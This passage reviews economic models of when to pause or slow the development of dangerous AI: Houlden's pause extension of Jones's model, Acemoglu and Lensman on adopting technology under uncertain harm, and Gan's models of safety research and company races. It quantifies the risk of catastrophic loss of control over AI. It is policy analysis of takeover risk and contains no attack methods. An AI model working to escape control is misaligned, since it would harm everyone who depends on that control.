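Houlden added pauses to Jones's model of how long to run a dangerous AI. The economy grows by 30% a year while the AI runs and by 2% a year before and after. Running the AI also carries a 1% annual hazard of extinction. In the first exercise, a six-month pause cuts that hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare, by up to 3.27%, only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9%. Otherwise it lowered welfare.

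Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile in only a few cases, including one where a 13-year pause cut the hazard to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had stopped at a local optimum instead of the best pause overall. New code found worthwhile pauses in more cases, but the post still shows the original table.

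The difference affects Houlden's conclusion that a pause requires rapid safety progress and either a low γ or a low discount rate. With γ at 2, v at 6 and a hazard that falls by 10% a year, a new calculation gives a best pause of about 14 years at a discount rate of 2%, and about 5 years at 4%. At 2%, the planner then runs the AI for about six years instead of two and a half, yet total extinction risk falls from 2.4% to 1.5%. Even the first six months of waiting raise welfare slightly at both discount rates, so the six-month results for higher γ may also have understated the benefit of waiting.

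The gains are small, about 1% of the future's value in the first case and 0.2% in the second, because a planner with bounded utility has little to gain from this AI anyway.

### Waiting to find out whether there is a danger

Waiting can also help even when nobody is making the technology safer, because time may reveal whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming.

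Leaving out differences in how well the technology suits each sector, a sector should adopt once

Y₁ − Y₀ > p × (Y₀/(ρ − g₀) + (D − 1) × Y₁/(ρ − g₁))

Y₀ and Y₁ are the sector's output with the old and new technologies, and g₀ and g₁ are those technologies' growth rates. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Y₁, and p is the yearly chance of a disaster that the sector can't escape. The left side is the sector's gain from one year of use, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck.

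In their example, the planner starts with a 20% belief that a disaster will come at some point. If one is coming, it has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one. So p starts at 0.5% a year (20% × 5% × 50%). The discount rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and damages range from one to five times output. The best path is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. Every sector has adopted it after about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

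Faster progress therefore justifies slower adoption, which is the paper's most surprising result. This follows from the term ρ − g₁. Damages grow with the technology's capabilities, so the present value of lasting damage is 71 times the first year's loss if g₁ is 2.6% and 500 times if g₁ is 3.8%. The benefit on the left side has no such multiplier, because a sector that waits a year loses only that year's gain. If no disaster happens, it can adopt next year and still get all the later growth. For a sector with a D of 3, the best adoption date moves from year 35 to year 48.

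The result has several conditions:

- Damages must exceed what the technology produces. If they are smaller, faster progress speeds up adoption.
- It may not hold in the early years, because faster progress also widens the productivity gap between the technologies.
- The new technology must keep improving while nobody uses it. If it improved only through use, a delay would cost much more than one year's gain.
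- People must learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. If early use taught them more, trying it in a few sectors could be better.

Acemoglu and Lensman also measure harm in lost output and assume that the planner is neutral towards risk. Their model therefore leaves out the two things that matter most in Jones's models, an upper limit on utility and a separate value on being alive. Their example is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the specific transition lengths of 40 or 60 years.

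### Safety research that protects later systems

In the models so far, safety improves at an assumed rate while everyone waits. Gan instead describes an AI company that divides its computing between customers, research on more capable AI and research on safety. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, at a speed of

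dF/dt = f(F) × √(x × C)

where C is the company's computing, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The function f rises tenfold over the period because better AI speeds up AI research. The monthly hazard is

h = (h₁(F) + h₂(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

The first part, h₁, is state risk from operating an AI at that level. The second is transition risk, which is proportional to the speed of advance. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and it reduces both parts by the same proportion. Knowledge grows by

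dS/dt = 0.086 × a × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5%))

each month, where s is now the share of computing spent on safety and a is the productivity of safety research. When a is 1 and s is 5%, the assumed share at full speed, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After a year, e^(−12 × 0.086), or about 36%, of the later hazard remains.

The 36% comes from two expert judgments and Gan's choice of how to represent a policy, rather than from measurement. Gan takes a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the whole period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control over AI. The group also judged that a strict government limit on risk would lower the chance to about 40%. Gan treats that limit as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the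 pause to have that effect.

If research were this productive, the case for delay would be very strong. Under the rule from the start of this section, a planner with a cutoff of 16% and a discount rate of 3% would wait until the risk was below 0.5%. If research were a tenth as productive, the planner would adopt once the risk fell to just under 4%.

### When to pause

In Gan's model, another month of waiting lowers total risk if

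hazard removed by a month's learning > hazard from a month of standing still

The left side is the monthly gain in knowledge times the remaining hazard. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.39, or 0.119, where 1.39 is the cumulative hazard for a 75% chance of catastrophe. Standing still adds a hazard of only 0.002, because the first AI is not very dangerous. The advantage of standing still shrinks as capability rises and turns negative after about 16 months, because by then the current AI is itself dangerous and little future hazard is left to prevent.

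This favours an early pause. Moving all capability research into safety for the first 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Bostrom prefers to move quickly to a very capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, partly because better AI could make safety research more productive.

Gan tests that argument. If research becomes three times as productive over the period, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later systems, the best pause starts after nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one. So the case for a late pause depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and on whether the finished AI is safe to study. In Bostrom's model the danger comes at launch, whereas in Gan's an advanced AI is dangerous every month it operates.

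### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Governments would have to set rules before learning the true value of a. Gan considers two promises a government might want to make: to cap the monthly hazard, and to keep AI from falling more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. The cap is 4.9% a month for three companies combined, close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1% for each.

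Without any safety knowledge, the final AI would have a state risk about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge, S, must reach log(57), or 4.05. If the company used all its computing for safety research and a were 1, S would grow by 0.236 a month and take at least 17.2 months to reach that level. The period can last at most 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay. If a is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, no policy can keep both promises.

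A policy that does keep them requires a to be at least 0.69. The company puts all its computing into safety for the first year, then follows the original schedule a year late. Computing has quadrupled by then, so the schedule takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. If a is 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the government can be sure that a is at least 1, another version of the policy reduces this loss to 4.1%. Gan doesn't determine whether any policy works when a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

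If safety research is less productive than that, a government that insists on the ceiling has to accept a longer delay. Gan's version of the ceiling delays AI by 12 months when a is 1, by 25 months when it is 0.5 and by 52 months when it is 0.25. Rules that fix how companies divide their computing keep the schedule predictable, but the risk then depends on how well safety research works. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing capability research so that it finishes a year late raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems.

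The ceiling also permits more danger than it seems to. A hazard that stays at 4.9% a month for 30 months would produce a 77% chance of catastrophe. The 8% chance is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until the end.

### Why competing companies go faster

These models have one decision-maker, but Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a case in which a separate firm decides when each sector adopts. Firms adopt too early because they ignore part of the harm to everyone else, and sectors may adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so a sector that does great social harm might be among the first to adopt.

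Competition gives AI developers a second reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model of capability and safety to three companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three businesses. If there is no catastrophe, each company's business has some value, and one company also wins a prize for market leadership worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning this prize.

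Consider a company that slows down by one month. It loses 0.25% of its expected value to discounting and 2.5% through lower odds of winning the prize. In return, it reduces the danger from its own research, which is only a third of the industry's. So if V is the cumulative hazard that a month's delay by the whole industry would remove, the company slows down only if

V/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%

which means that V must be above 8.3%. If a common rule slowed all three together, nobody would lose ground in the race and the industry would get the whole reduction in hazard. The delay would then be worthwhile whenever V was above 0.25%. The competing companies demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

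With competition, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The best common rule extends the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%.

This rule maximises the companies' joint profits and isn't the social planner's choice. The companies earn their reward only at the end, so a world without advanced AI is worth nothing to them, and their cutoff under the first rule in this section is 100%. A planner with a cutoff of 16% and the same discount rate would lose much less by waiting and would probably go even more slowly. But the planner would also count customers' benefits from each improvement along the way, which Gan leaves out.

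### Which policies slow the race

The table shows what happens when one feature of the race changes.

| Change | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the pace of the common rule | 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| Every company spends 25% of its computing on safety | 16 months | 54% |
| Two companies instead of three | 28 months | 53% |
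| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

One company slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule does, because its rivals keep racing. Requiring more safety research helps, but the companies respond by advancing faster. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

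Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but not to limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, such an agreement can lower risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to race.

Complete openness would also slow the companies to the pace the common rule would set. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have less reason to hurry. But real companies would probably publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The model also leaves out misuse by people who would gain access to dangerous capabilities, so this result is a weak argument for open-source AI.

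Taxes can also work. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the right tax equals the expected harm that a firm's use of the technology imposes on others, and it has to differ between sectors. A single tax rate can delay adoption everywhere, but it can't stop the sectors where the technology is most harmful from adopting it first. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in those sectors until experience suggests that it is safe. Both the ban and sector-specific taxes require regulators to know roughly where the harm would occur.

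### How the results change with other judgments

Gan assumes the speed of the race rather than deriving it. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan also assumes that companies spend half their computing on capability research. Gan then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them spend that much. The model shows how large the gap would be if competition made companies race at that speed, but it isn't evidence that competition does.

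The 75% is near the top of the range of expert estimates. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and AI researchers' median survey answers are lower still, at 5 to 10%. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they aren't direct substitutes. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Companies would then slow down if doing so reduced the hazard by 1.7% a month, instead of 8.3%, but this is still seven times what the common rule requires. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no prize can explain the assumed speed.

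A lower risk also reduces the prize's share of the gap. At a 75% risk, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap on average, and the rest comes from companies ignoring the danger to each other. At a 25% risk, the prize accounts for 44%. Removing the prize would therefore achieve less, and a common rule would have a greater advantage over removing the prize.

The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 don't depend on the 75%, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. They depend much more on whether early safety knowledge remains useful. If half of it stops being useful as capability rises, a policy of learning first requires research to be more productive than the fitted value.

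Better safety research also helps less when companies compete than when a planner sets the pace. If it were 25% more productive and companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66%. If safety research were 25% less productive, they would race almost as fast as possible and the chance would rise to 89%.
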